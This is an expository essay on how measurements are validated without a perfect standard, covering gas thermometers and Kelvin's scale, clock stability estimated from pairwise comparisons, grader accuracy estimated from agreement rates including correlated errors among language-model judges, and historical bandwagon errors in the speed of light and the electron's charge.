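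Regnault varied the amount of air in his thermometers, filling one to a pressure of 763 millimetres at the freezing point and another to 583. He compared them at temperatures up to 340 degrees, and their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees. *High Temperatures*, an early twentieth-century textbook, gives further results. When he roughly doubled the density of the air, the readings differed by 0.13 degrees at about 324. Thermometers filled with hydrogen or carbon dioxide stayed within about 0.2 degrees of air, a difference Regnault attributed to experimental error. Sulphur dioxide failed, reading almost 3 degrees lower than air at about 320.

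He chose air for measuring high temperatures, although his own apparatus contained mercury thermometers. The thin tubes connecting the bulb to the pressure gauge held some air at a different temperature, which he measured with a mercury thermometer. According to the NYU notes, this was acceptable because the tubes held little air, so a small error in its temperature barely affected the result. The final readings also had to pass the comparison, whatever instruments he had used to obtain them.

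### What agreement left open

Thermometers can pass Regnault's test and still share an error. If a liquid expanded so unevenly that every thermometer containing it showed T²/100 when the true temperature was T, they would all read 0 at 0 and 100 at 100, but 25 at 50.

The test could also have failed to single out one type of thermometer. Within each of several types, the thermometers might have agreed with one another but not with those of other types, or no type might have passed. Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, adds that an experimenter can always think of something else to vary. Regnault therefore had to judge when he had varied enough. His judgement was informed, because he had seen the same method reveal inconsistencies in mercury and sulphur dioxide thermometers.

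Pierre Chappuis, at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, later made more precise comparisons of thermometers filled with different gases, at temperatures between 0 and 100 degrees. *High Temperatures* reports that the nitrogen thermometer read about 0.01 degrees higher than the hydrogen one in the middle of this range, and about 0.06 degrees higher than the carbon dioxide one at 50 degrees. These differences were systematic, but far too small for Regnault's apparatus to detect. They showed that the thermometers could not all be exactly right, but not which of them, if any, was.

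### A scale that does not depend on a substance

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, admired Regnault's results, but in 1848 he wrote in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* that the air thermometer gave only "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference", though one close enough for practical use. He wanted a definition of temperature that did not refer to air or any other substance.

Thomson based his temperature scale on the theory of heat engines. A steam engine takes heat from a hot boiler, does work, and gives off heat to something colder. The French engineer Sadi Carnot had argued in 1824 that the work a perfect engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures, not on whether the engine contains steam or air. Thomson proposed defining the degree so that a unit of heat moving down by one degree in a perfect engine would produce the same amount of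 work at any temperature. When William Steele calculated the new scale from Regnault's data on steam, a reading of 200 on the air thermometer became about 180, although the two scales agreed at 0 and 100.

Thomson believed at the time that an engine gives off as much heat as it takes in. The English physicist James Joule persuaded him that it converts some of the heat into work, and in 1854 Thomson adopted a definition that fits this. If a perfect engine takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives off heat Q₂ at temperature T₂, then

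T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂.

This fixes the ratio of two temperatures, and choosing the size of a degree then fixes their values. Suppose the engine takes in 1,366 units of heat at the boiling point and gives off 1,000 at the freezing point. The boiling temperature is then 1.366 times the freezing temperature. If the two are also 100 degrees apart, the freezing point is 100/0.366, or about 273, degrees above absolute zero.

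Nobody can build a perfect engine, so the definition needed a connection to a real instrument. Thomson argued that a thermometer containing an *ideal gas* would follow his scale exactly. Such a gas would not change temperature when pushed through a porous plug from high pressure to low. Joule and Thomson reported in *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion* that air cooled by 0.0176 degrees for each pound per square inch of pressure it lost, and carbon dioxide by 0.0833, so neither gas was ideal.

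According to the NYU notes, they calculated from the cooling that an air thermometer would read 0.04 degrees too high at 40 degrees and 0.41 degrees too low at 300. The second error is larger than any disagreement in Regnault's comparisons of air thermometers. Thermometers that contain air at similar densities share most of such an error, so it largely cancels when one compares them.

### Correcting the thermometer with its own readings

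The correction seems to be circular, because Joule and Thomson had measured the cooling with ordinary thermometers. Later work by Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier, which the NYU notes date to 1887, shows how to go round the circle and still improve the result. They wrote the behaviour of a real gas as

pv = (1 − φ)RT,

where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant and T is the absolute temperature. The small number φ is the gas's departure from the ideal. For air, the cooling experiments gave

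φ = 0.001173 × (p/p₀) × (T₀/T)³,

where p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice. To find T one needs φ, and to find φ one needs T. The solution is to put the uncorrected reading into the formula for φ, use the result to correct the reading, and then repeat the calculation with the corrected value.

For air at standard pressure, with an uncorrected reading of 300 degrees above absolute zero and R held fixed for simplicity, the first round gives a φ of 0.00088 and raises the reading to 300.265 degrees. The second lowers it by 0.0007 degrees, and the third changes it by about two millionths of a degree. The readings converge because φ depends only weakly on temperature. An error of one degree in the temperature put into the formula shifts the answer by less than 0.003 degrees. If it shifted the answer by more than one degree, the error would grow with each round.

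Convergence does not show that the formula is correct. If the constant 0.001173 were 10% too large, the calculation would converge just as quickly, to 300.29 instead of 300.26. The information about air came from outside the calculation, from measurements of how it cooled, and Carnot's theory connected those measurements to temperature.

The finished scale can still be tested by correcting other gases in the same way. Carbon dioxide cooled nearly five times as much as air, so it needs a much larger correction. If the two gases' readings agree better after correction, that supports the corrections, because a bad formula could have made them differ more. Chang adds that a single small correction, which is all that Joule and Thomson made, does not prove that further corrections would keep getting smaller. In principle, someone has to show this for each gas.

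### Did the scale get closer to the truth?

Chang concludes from this history that nobody could have justified every step in advance or needed to, as long as each stage led to a better one. Scientists can recognise improvement by qualities such as consistency and precision, without comparing their readings with true temperatures. On this view, a kind of *coherentism*, later successes justify the imperfect starting point. Chang goes further and holds that scientific progress cannot mean getting closer to the truth, because nobody has access to the truth apart from theories and instruments.

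Measurements of mercury's freezing point show how much imperfect instruments can support one another. A mercury thermometer can't measure this temperature because the mercury solidifies. In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet used a thermocouple, which produces a current that varies with temperature, after checking it against an air thermometer. He got −40.5°C, and the NYU notes report that six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that. Granados Mateo treats the result as a case of fallible standards justifying one another. But the modern value is −38.8°C, so Pouillet's instruments agreed with one another more closely than with that value. A coherentist can say that later rounds of the same process corrected the error, while a realist will say that the later value is closer to a freezing point that mercury had all along.

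Realists about measurement think that measurements estimate quantities that exist whether or not anyone measures them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives some of their reasons. Scientists try to reduce measurement error, and error is hard to make sense of if there is no true value. True values would also explain why different methods often give similar results.

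Isaac accepts Chang's history but rejects the conclusion that success is only a matter of coherence. People can redraw categories to handle an awkward case, as when biologists decide whether to count birds as dinosaurs. But if water boils at 101.2 degrees in one vessel and 100 in another, no definition of boiling removes the 1.2-degree difference. Investigators can choose vessels that give steadier results, but only if such vessels exist. Greater precision therefore requires something in the world to be stable, as well as agreement among investigators.

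Isaac also relies on agreement between methods that assume different theories. Early twentieth-century physicists obtained similar values for Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of substance, from the jiggling of small particles in a liquid and from the electric charge on oil drops, where jiggling interfered with the measurement. Isaac concludes that successful measurement reveals real fixed points and the distances between them on a scale, even if scientists later change their minds about what those points are.

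His argument is stronger for the fixed points than for the distances between them. Steam at standard pressure brings a good thermometer back to the same mark, which no convention could make happen. But a well-made alcohol thermometer could also return reliably to 44 where mercury reads 50, so repeatability doesn't determine the spacing. Independence from any particular substance doesn't determine it either, because Thomson's two definitions are both independent in this way and space the degrees differently. In 1854 *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion* acknowledged that any function of the quantity in Carnot's theory could serve as a definition of temperature. Physicists chose one that stayed close to the air thermometer.

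That choice was partly for convenience, but they could not choose how much air cools in a porous plug or how far an air thermometer departs from the chosen scale at 300 degrees. To this extent, Isaac is right that the world constrains the result. But a precise and widely shared value can still be inaccurate, as when physicists agreed on a wrong speed of light.

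## Estimating the errors of clocks and of graders from their disagreements

When Chappuis compared gas thermometers, he found that they could not all be exactly right, but he could not tell how far off each one was. With three clocks, engineers can sometimes use the disagreements to calculate how unsteady each one is, without a better clock to check them against. Statisticians do something similar with graders, who may be doctors or computer programs, using the rates at which they agree to estimate how often each is right. Both calculations work well if the errors are independent and go wrong in much the same way if they are not.

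### Three clocks and no perfect one

An atomic clock keeps time by counting the cycles of an oscillator whose frequency is nearly constant. Engineers want to know how much the frequency wanders, but they can measure it only against another clock, which wanders too. Gray and Allan solved this problem with a third clock in *A Method for Estimating the Frequency Stability of an Individual Oscillator* (1974). Engineers call their method the *three-cornered hat*.

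It measures unsteadiness by the *Allan variance*. To find this for periods of a day, one takes the clock's average frequency on each day, squares the change from one day to the next, averages the squares and halves the result. Let σ_A² be the variance of clock A and σ_AB² the variance of the difference between A and B. If the clocks wander independently, their variances add:

σ_AB² = σ_A² + σ_B², σ_AC² = σ_A² + σ_C² and σ_BC² = σ_B² + σ_C².

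Adding the first two and subtracting the third leaves twice the variance of A, so

σ_A² = ½(σ_AB² + σ_AC² − σ_BC²).

Suppose the true variances of A, B and C are 1, 4 and 9. The three comparisons then give 5, 10 and 13. From these an engineer can calculate A's variance as ½(5 + 10 − 13) = 1, and the same formula gives 4 for B and 9 for C. The same arithmetic gave the heights of three metal plates.

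The method can estimate the errors of a clock that is better than all the clocks it is compared with. Gray and Allan tested this by simulating eight caesium clocks over 800 days, one of them about ten times steadier from day to day than the other seven. They knew each clock's true errors from the simulation, but used only the time differences between pairs of clocks in the calculation. The seven poorer clocks form 21 pairs, and each pair, together with the good clock, gives one estimate of the good clock's errors. They averaged the 21 estimates, giving more weight to those from pairs of steadier clocks, and the result came very close to the true value.

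They also tried the method on real clocks, a hydrogen maser and a group of caesium clocks. They estimated the noise of the maser and of the caesium group's average, and the sum was nearly the same as the noise they measured by comparing the maser with the group directly. This is weaker evidence than the simulation, because nobody had a perfect clock to compare the maser with. The result shows that the estimates are consistent with each other, but the check would have missed a disturbance common to all the clocks.

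Even when it works, the three-cornered hat measures precision, not accuracy. A clock that gains exactly one second every day has a constant frequency, so its Allan variance is zero.

### When two clocks share a disturbance

Gray and Allan considered independence a modest assumption, since anyone who cares about a clock's stability has probably isolated it well. Tavella and Premoli (1991) report in *Characterization of frequency standard instability by estimation of their covariance matrix* that engineers had by then seen realistic cases of clocks whose errors were correlated, mostly because of their surroundings. For example, two clocks in one room might both speed up when the room warms.

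Suppose clocks A and B have variances of 1 and 4 and tend to wander together, with a covariance of 1.5. The variance of the difference between them drops from 5 to 1 + 4 − 2 × 1.5 = 2, while the variances of their differences from C stay at 10 and 13. The formula now gives variances of −0.5 for A, 2.5 for B and 10.5 for C. A and B look steadier than they are and C looks less steady, so an engineer who weighted the clocks by these estimates would rely too much on A and B.

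A variance cannot be negative, so the −0.5 shows that something is wrong, but correlated errors are not the only possible cause. Gray and Allan attributed negative results to chance, because a short run of data from noisy reference clocks can push the estimate for a very steady clock below zero. Correlated errors also often produce no negative estimate. With a covariance of 0.5 instead of 1.5, the estimates are 0.5, 3.5 and 9.5, which are wrong but still possible variances. If the warming room adds the same fluctuation, with a variance of 2, to all three clocks, their true variances rise to 3, 6 and 11, but the differences between the clocks do not change, so the formula still gives 1, 4 and 9.

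If covariances are allowed, three clocks have six unknowns and only three comparisons. From all the solutions that fit, Tavella and Premoli choose a mathematically possible one with as little correlation among the clocks as possible. This gets rid of negative variances, but the preference for low correlation is an assumption. When the ordinary method gives possible values, theirs gives the same ones, so it would return the same wrong answers in the example with a covariance of 0.5. *Estimating the stability of N clocks with correlations* (2000) develops the approach further, applies it to clocks at the US Naval Observatory, and derives the weights that make an average of correlated clocks as steady as possible.

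BIPM computes International Atomic Time from a weighted average of several hundred clocks in many countries. This average is very steady, but it could run slightly fast or slow, and comparing the clocks with one another would not show this. BIPM therefore adjusts the average's rate to match a small number of *primary standards*, laboratory clocks that realise the definition of the second as 9,192,631,770 cycles of a particular radiation of the caesium atom. The physicists who run these clocks measure the effects known to shift that frequency, such as magnetic fields and heat, and correct for each one.

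### From clocks to graders

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied a medical version of the problem, in which several people examine the same patients and some of their recorded findings are wrong. Dawid and Skene estimated how often each observer errs without knowing the patients' true condition.

Their model, as described in the documentation of Stan, a statistics program, assumes that each patient belongs to one true category, that each category has some frequency in the population, and that each observer has a certain probability of giving each response to patients of each category. The calculation can start from a guess at the true categories, such as the majority's verdict on each patient, and score every observer against that guess. It then works out the categories again, giving more weight to the observers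 with better scores, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene called the procedure slow but sure, but it may stop at a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) avoids this problem by calculating the accuracies from the covariances of the votes.

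The simplest case needs only pencil and paper. Suppose every question has two possible answers, each correct equally often, and the graders make independent errors that are equally likely whichever answer is correct. Let q be twice a grader's accuracy minus one, so that q is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one who tosses a coin. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong. If a_ij is the share of questions on which graders i and j agree, then

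2a_ij − 1 = q_i q_j.

Three graders give three such products, and these are enough to find each q. For grader A,

q_A² = (q_A q_B)(q_A q_C)/(q_B q_C).

Suppose A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Their values of q are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Someone who knows only these three agreement rates can compute q_A² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, which gives q_A = 0.8 and an accuracy of 90%. The other two accuracies follow in the same way.

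Shared errors distort the estimates, as they do with clocks. If A and B were independent, they would both be wrong on 2% of questions. Suppose they are both wrong on 5%, perhaps because they learned from the same textbook. Their agreement rises to 80%, and the estimated accuracies become about 0.95, 0.84 and 0.68. The estimates are too high for A and B and too low for C, whose errors are independent. If B is wrong on every question that A gets wrong, they agree on 90% of questions, and the formula gives A an accuracy of 102%. Like the negative variance, this impossible figure is a warning that appears only when the shared error is large.

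### The premise that graders beat chance

The three agreement rates have a second explanation. If A, B and C are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, their values of q are −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4. The pairwise products are the same as before, so the graders still agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions. The individual votes can't distinguish the two explanations either, since they fit a reversed answer key equally well.

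To rule this out, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), require every grader to be wrong less than half the time, which they call very reasonable. Jaffe and colleagues require only that more than half of the graders do better than chance. The votes can show that a grader usually disagrees with the others, but not which side is usually right. For example, if C were right only 30% of the time and A and B were as accurate as before, C would agree with A on 34% of questions and with B on 38%, both less than half.

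If one answer is more common than the other, a single outside fact can show which explanation is right. Suppose doctors are screening patients for a disease, and the first explanation of their votes implies that 10% of the patients have it. The reversed explanation then implies that 90% do. Anyone who knows from a separate survey that the disease is fairly rare can reject the reversed explanation and estimate the doctors' error rates from their votes.

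The premise that most graders do better than chance has outside support when the graders are classifiers that people trained on correct labels and tested on similar questions. The premise is much less safe for questions that invite a popular mistake, because most graders may do worse than chance on them.

### Trying it on classifiers with known errors

Platanios and colleagues tested their methods on classifiers whose true error rates they could measure. The first set came from NELL, a system that learned facts from web pages. Four of its classifiers decided whether a phrase belonged to a category such as rivers or beverages. One used the phrase's spelling, and the others used the adjectives, verbs and longer expressions that appeared near it. The researchers had correct labels for about 20,000 phrases in each of 15 categories, but used them only to check the estimates.

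When three of the classifiers were assumed to err independently, their estimated error rates differed from the true rates by an average of 2.8 percentage points, which is a lot when many of the true rates are below 10%. Some estimates also fell outside the permitted range of 0 to 50%. NELL's designers had worked hard to make the classifiers independent, but the classifiers erred together roughly nine times as often as independent ones would have.

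The researchers then dropped the assumption of independence. Four classifiers have 15 unknown error rates, counting the rates at which each group of them errs together, but only 11 agreement rates. Many solutions therefore fit, and the method picks the one closest to independence. Its estimates of the error rates were off by 0.49 percentage points on average, and it ranked the four classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. On a harder task, telling from brain scans which of two passages of a novel a person was reading, its estimates were off by 4.4 points with eight classifiers and by 11 with four.

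These results are good, but they depend on the errors being about as independent as the agreement rates allow, which Tavella and Premoli also assume about clocks. If graders A and B agree 80% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%, the method would give A, B and C accuracies of 0.95, 0.84 and 0.68, because those fit the agreement rates with fully independent errors.

### How often language models err together

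Developers now use panels of language models to grade text, and some train a model by rewarding answers that match the majority of its own attempts. How strongly agreement indicates correctness depends on how many errors the graders or attempts share. Several researchers measured this in 2025 and 2026, using questions with known answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, against 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. Comparing better models may therefore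 miss a larger share of their errors, even though they make fewer.

The pattern also appears outside general knowledge tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 was right, but the vote could not identify which one.

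Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of independent votes. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation.

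The correct answers in this test were the majority opinions of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But this does not explain most of the result, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on the items where at least 80% of the people agreed. They were worth 2.0 votes on a different task with more clear-cut answers, choosing the better of two responses.

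Adding judges makes a panel's scores more consistent, which can be misleading because the scores may be hardly more accurate. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) separates each judge's random noise from its bias. If twelve judges have biases with a correlation of 0.9, averaging their scores cuts the noise to 29% of a single judge's but reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 judges with independent biases would.

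Kohli also tried the Dawid-Skene method on the nine judges. On the main data set it was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less than a simple majority vote. On another it beat the vote by 0.8 points but still fell well short of independent judges. This is probably because the judges share errors, which also spoil the estimates for clocks. When several judges make the same mistake, the method treats their agreement as a sign of skill and gives less weight to whoever disagreed.

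Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three graders answer four questions, each is wrong on two of them, and each pair is wrong together on exactly one. These figures fit two different cases. In the first, all three graders are wrong on one question, and each is wrong alone on one of the others. In the second, a different pair is wrong on each of three questions, and the three are never all wrong at once.

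*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general result and finds that it matters in practice. All 67 models in the pool, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have got those problems right. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only about 2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but even 3% is above the prediction.

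Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 models by reading each one's verdict on true and false claims from its internal activity. Pairs from different model families had an average error correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Yet both members of a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims across families and 9.8% within them, and a second way of reading the verdicts gave a difference in the opposite direction. The reason is that two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ both accept a false claim with probability

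p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Lowering the correlation ρ shrinks only the second term. Replacing a judge with one that is more independent but less accurate can therefore increase the number of errors that both miss.

### Finding some shared errors without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that two models share errors without knowing any correct answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." Exactly one of the claims is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. Logic provides the extra information, much as knowing that the angles of a circle add up to 360 degrees helps a technician measure them.

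The count of such cases gives only a minimum number of errors. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those pairs they also accept the true claim, which is a visible contradiction. In the other four they reject the true claim, and their answers look like those of two models that are right. In the experiments, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in writing were false, and contradictions could prove that at least 11% were false. The test is weakest for the models people most want to use, because nearly all the errors of a model trained to avoid contradictions are consistent with its other answers.

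A judge's numerical scores have the same limitation. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that comparing several judges' scores cannot reveal an error common to all the judges without an external standard or an extra assumption. People often use human ratings as the standard, but the human raters may share the judges' errors, for instance if they also favour long answers. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) offers a formula for estimating that overlap. The formula assumes that a single common factor accounts for everything the judges' errors share, which the paper calls untestable.

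### When agreement still predicts accuracy

Agreement is weaker evidence when graders share errors, but it is still useful. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same verdict, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one disagreed, so someone who can check only some verdicts would do well to start with the split ones. But the unanimous verdicts were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if the judges' errors were independent.

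A model's agreement with itself is a similar signal. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three versions of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025. Students on a university course had collected the answers by asking each question 50 times. In every condition, the model tended to be right more often on questions where it repeated itself more, but the relationship was weak, with correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. As one would expect from the witness calculation, it was stronger for competition mathematics, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, than for science questions with four options.

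Consistency was the weakest sign of correctness in the largest version, GPT-4.1. It gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on most of the science questions, and 48% of those confident answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step, was wrong on 28% of its confident answers. Some of the consistency came from the position of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and both models chose option D less often than chance whatever it contained.

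In a smaller check, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Haiku 4.5, from a different company, on 46 science questions. Both models were wrong on 15 of them, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option, about twice as many as would be expected from their general preferences for certain options. A few questions may have had faulty answer keys, which would make correct models look as if they shared an error.

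Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. A rule that stopped once the answers had converged used 60% fewer samples than asking 50 times, with the same error rate. The majority answer doesn't have to be right for this to work, because the rule only has to predict the remaining answers.

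## When physicists agreed on a wrong speed of light

Physicists who measured the speed of light in the 1930s used different kinds of apparatus, but for about ten years they agreed on a value roughly 16 km/s too low, probably because they knew one another's results. Language models may also share errors, because they learned from similar text.

### A value that seemed settled

The American physicist Albert Michelson measured the speed of light by sending light from a rotating mirror to a distant fixed mirror and back. The rotating mirror turned slightly while the light was travelling, which shifted the returning image, and the size of the shift gave the speed. In 1929 he began a more ambitious version, for which he built a mile-long vacuum tube. He died early in the work, and his collaborators Francis Pease and Fred Pearson took almost 3,000 readings. According to Time magazine, they announced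 in 1933 that the readings varied systematically, which raised the question of whether the speed of light was constant.

Isaac gives their published average and the values that followed:

| Year | Source | Speed (km/s) | Stated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 | 6 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 | 15 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 | 10 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 | 14 |
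| 1941 | Birge's recommended value | 299,776 | 4 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 | 9 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 | 2 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 | 2.4 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 | 0.25 |

The speed of light is now set at 299,792.458 kilometres per second. Beauchemin and Staley explain in *Uncertainty* (2026) that metrologists made this value exact in 1983, when they fixed it to define the metre, and that they based it on a 1972 measurement with an error of about one metre per second.

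Anderson and Hüttel made a beam of light flicker, sent it along a short path and a long one, and calculated the speed from how far one flicker lagged behind the other. Pease and Pearson had used a rotating mirror instead, so the close agreement between the results looked like strong evidence.

Raymond Birge, a physicist at Berkeley, compiled recommended values of the physical constants. In 1929 he chose an earlier result of Michelson's for the speed of light, 299,796 ± 4 km/s, which was nearly right. In 1941, as Bokulich and Bocchi describe in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, he replaced it with a weighted average of eight results, which six investigators had obtained by four methods. The new value was wrong but had the same stated error, and Birge wrote that the value had "at last settled down".

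The new value was wrong by four times that error. Grégis (2018) notes in *Assessing accuracy in measurement* that Birge used *probable errors*, which should cover the true value only half the time. Even so, chance alone would produce a miss this large less than 1% of the time.

### Stopping when the answer looks right

In 1957, Birge noted that the eight results had agreed about twice as well as their stated errors would lead one to expect. He thought it very unlikely that four different methods would err in the same direction by about the same amount by chance. His colleague Ernest Lawrence suggested an explanation. A new precision experiment has many faults and at first gives results far from the accepted value. The experimenter finds and removes faults until the result is close to that value, and then stops looking for more.

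Suppose the true speed is 299,792, the accepted value is 299,776, and an apparatus has three faults, which shift its reading by −40, +25 and −16. It first reads 299,761. The experimenter repairs the first fault, and the reading jumps to 299,801. That looks too high, so he keeps searching, repairs the second fault and gets 299,776. This matches the accepted value, so he publishes it, with the third fault still in place. Both repairs were sound, and he has done nothing dishonest. But if the accepted value had been 299,801, he would have stopped after the first repair and confirmed that value instead.

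Physicists call the resulting agreement a *bandwagon effect*. Each result near the accepted value makes that value look more secure, so the value helps produce its own confirmation, just as the gun and the clocks in Zanzibar confirmed each other.

The person who compiles the results can add to the effect. Most of Pease and Pearson's readings fell in a sharp peak, but many lay far from it. Birge treated the readings in the peak as "good" and the rest as "bad", and based the error of 6 km/s on the good ones. If he had used the scatter of all the readings, 13.3 km/s, as the error, the true speed would have differed from the measured one by less than one and a half times the error.

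The evidence for Lawrence's explanation is mostly circumstantial. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (Golub, 2023) discusses a review by Joshua Klein and Aaron Roodman of four other quantities whose accepted values changed. New measurements tended to fit the earlier averages better than today's values. Golub counters that the big changes came with big improvements in accuracy, which suggests that better techniques explain the changes, and Klein and Roodman say that they cannot prove bias.

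Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* reports a clearer case. Around 1915 Samuel Barnett measured a number that describes the electron's magnetism and got 2.0 and 2.3. The correct value is about 2. He then heard that Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas had found 1.02, close to the 1 that their theory predicted. Barnett repeated his experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4. A fault common to everyone's apparatus can't easily explain this, because Barnett's had been giving the right answer.

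### Radar and the ground surveys

During the Second World War, British engineers guided bombers with a radar system called Oboe, which located an aircraft by timing signals between it and two ground stations. The official speed of light gave systematic discrepancies, and the engineers found that 299,787.6 km/s removed most of them.

Carl Aslakson met the same problem when he adapted an American system, Shoran, for surveying. Shoran's distances did not match those surveyors had measured on the ground. He checked the equipment and the calculations for faults, and as a last resort calculated the speed of light that would make Shoran match each ground distance. The average was 299,792.4 kilometres per second. Mary Jane Camplair, analysing the mismatch for the Army Map Service, had separately arrived at 299,792.3. Both used Shoran data, so their agreement could not rule out a fault in Shoran.

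The pattern of the mismatch was more informative. Camplair's analysis confirmed that it varied with distance. Radar distance is the speed of light multiplied by travel time, so a speed 16 km/s too low makes every distance too short by the same proportion, about half a metre over 10 kilometres and 16 metres over 300. An unnoticed delay in the electronics would instead shift all distances by the same amount.

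Meanwhile, Louis Essen had measured the speed with radio waves in a metal cylinder, and Erik Bergstrand had measured it with flickering light sent over several kilometres. Physicists took time to accept the new value. A survey published in January 1951 chose a value midway between the old and new ones, but the next major survey, which used data up to 1952, excluded all measurements made before Aslakson's.

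### Isaac's argument for precision

Isaac argues that precision ended physicists' agreement on the wrong value, and that philosophers give it too little credit. As with thermometers, he takes precision as a sign of something stable in the world. Experimenters can assess it without relying on a physical theory that may be wrong, and it makes small disagreements visible.

Experimenters can sometimes turn a systematic error into scatter. One group measured the gravitational pull between two gold spheres a millimetre wide. People and vehicles moving nearby also pulled on the spheres in ways nobody could calculate, so the group moved one sphere back and forth in a regular rhythm. Only the pull between the spheres followed that rhythm, so the other pulls became background noise, which the group could reduce by taking more data.

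The speed-of-light results only partly support him. Essen's stated error was more than twice Birge's, and the two values differed by less than twice their combined error. The first laboratory sign of trouble therefore came from a different method rather than greater precision. Greater precision mattered later, when Bergstrand's 1950 measurement, with an error of 0.25 km/s, made the disagreement impossible to dismiss.

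Precision had also helped start the bandwagon, as Isaac acknowledges. With a scatter of 13.3 km/s, the average of 3,000 independent readings should be uncertain by only about 0.24 km/s. Pease and Pearson's average was wrong by 18 km/s, an error that more readings would not have corrected.

### The charge of the electron

Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge had a similar flaw, and in this case physicists found the cause. Millikan watched charged oil drops move through air between two metal plates. To calculate a drop's charge from its speed, he needed the viscosity of air, which determines how strongly air resists the drop. NIST's *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts* explains that he took this figure almost entirely from a measurement by one of his students, who had made a subtle mistake. The calculated charge is roughly proportional to the viscosity to the power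 3/2, so a viscosity 0.4% too low makes every drop's charge about 0.6% too low.

The correction came from a method that did not involve air. Physicists used X-rays to measure the spacing of atoms in a crystal and combined this with the crystal's density to find Avogadro's number, N. Other experiments had measured the Faraday constant, F, the total charge on N electrons. Dividing F by N gives the charge of one electron, which came to 4.802 in the units of the time, compared with Millikan's 4.774.

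DuMond, in *Pilgrims' Progress in Search of the Fundamental Constants*, recalls that Millikan defended his oil-drop value for a long time. Millikan suggested that X-rays might sample only the surface of a crystal, where the spacing could be unusual. DuMond and others did experiments that ruled this out, and in 1936 Millikan told DuMond that the oil-drop value would have to change. When physicists recalculated the value from Millikan's data with a corrected viscosity, it agreed with the X-ray value.

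Richard Feynman made this episode famous as a story about bias. He said each measurement of the electron's charge after Millikan's was a little higher than the last, because physicists looked harder for faults when their results were far from Millikan's. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) tests the story against published values. In units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, Millikan's value was 1.592 and today's is 1.602. X-ray measurements gave 1.592 in 1928, 1.599 in 1929 and 1.603 in 1931. Three more in 1935 gave values between 1.602 and 1.603. An oil-drop measurement in 1936 gave 1.585, which was lower than Millikan's.

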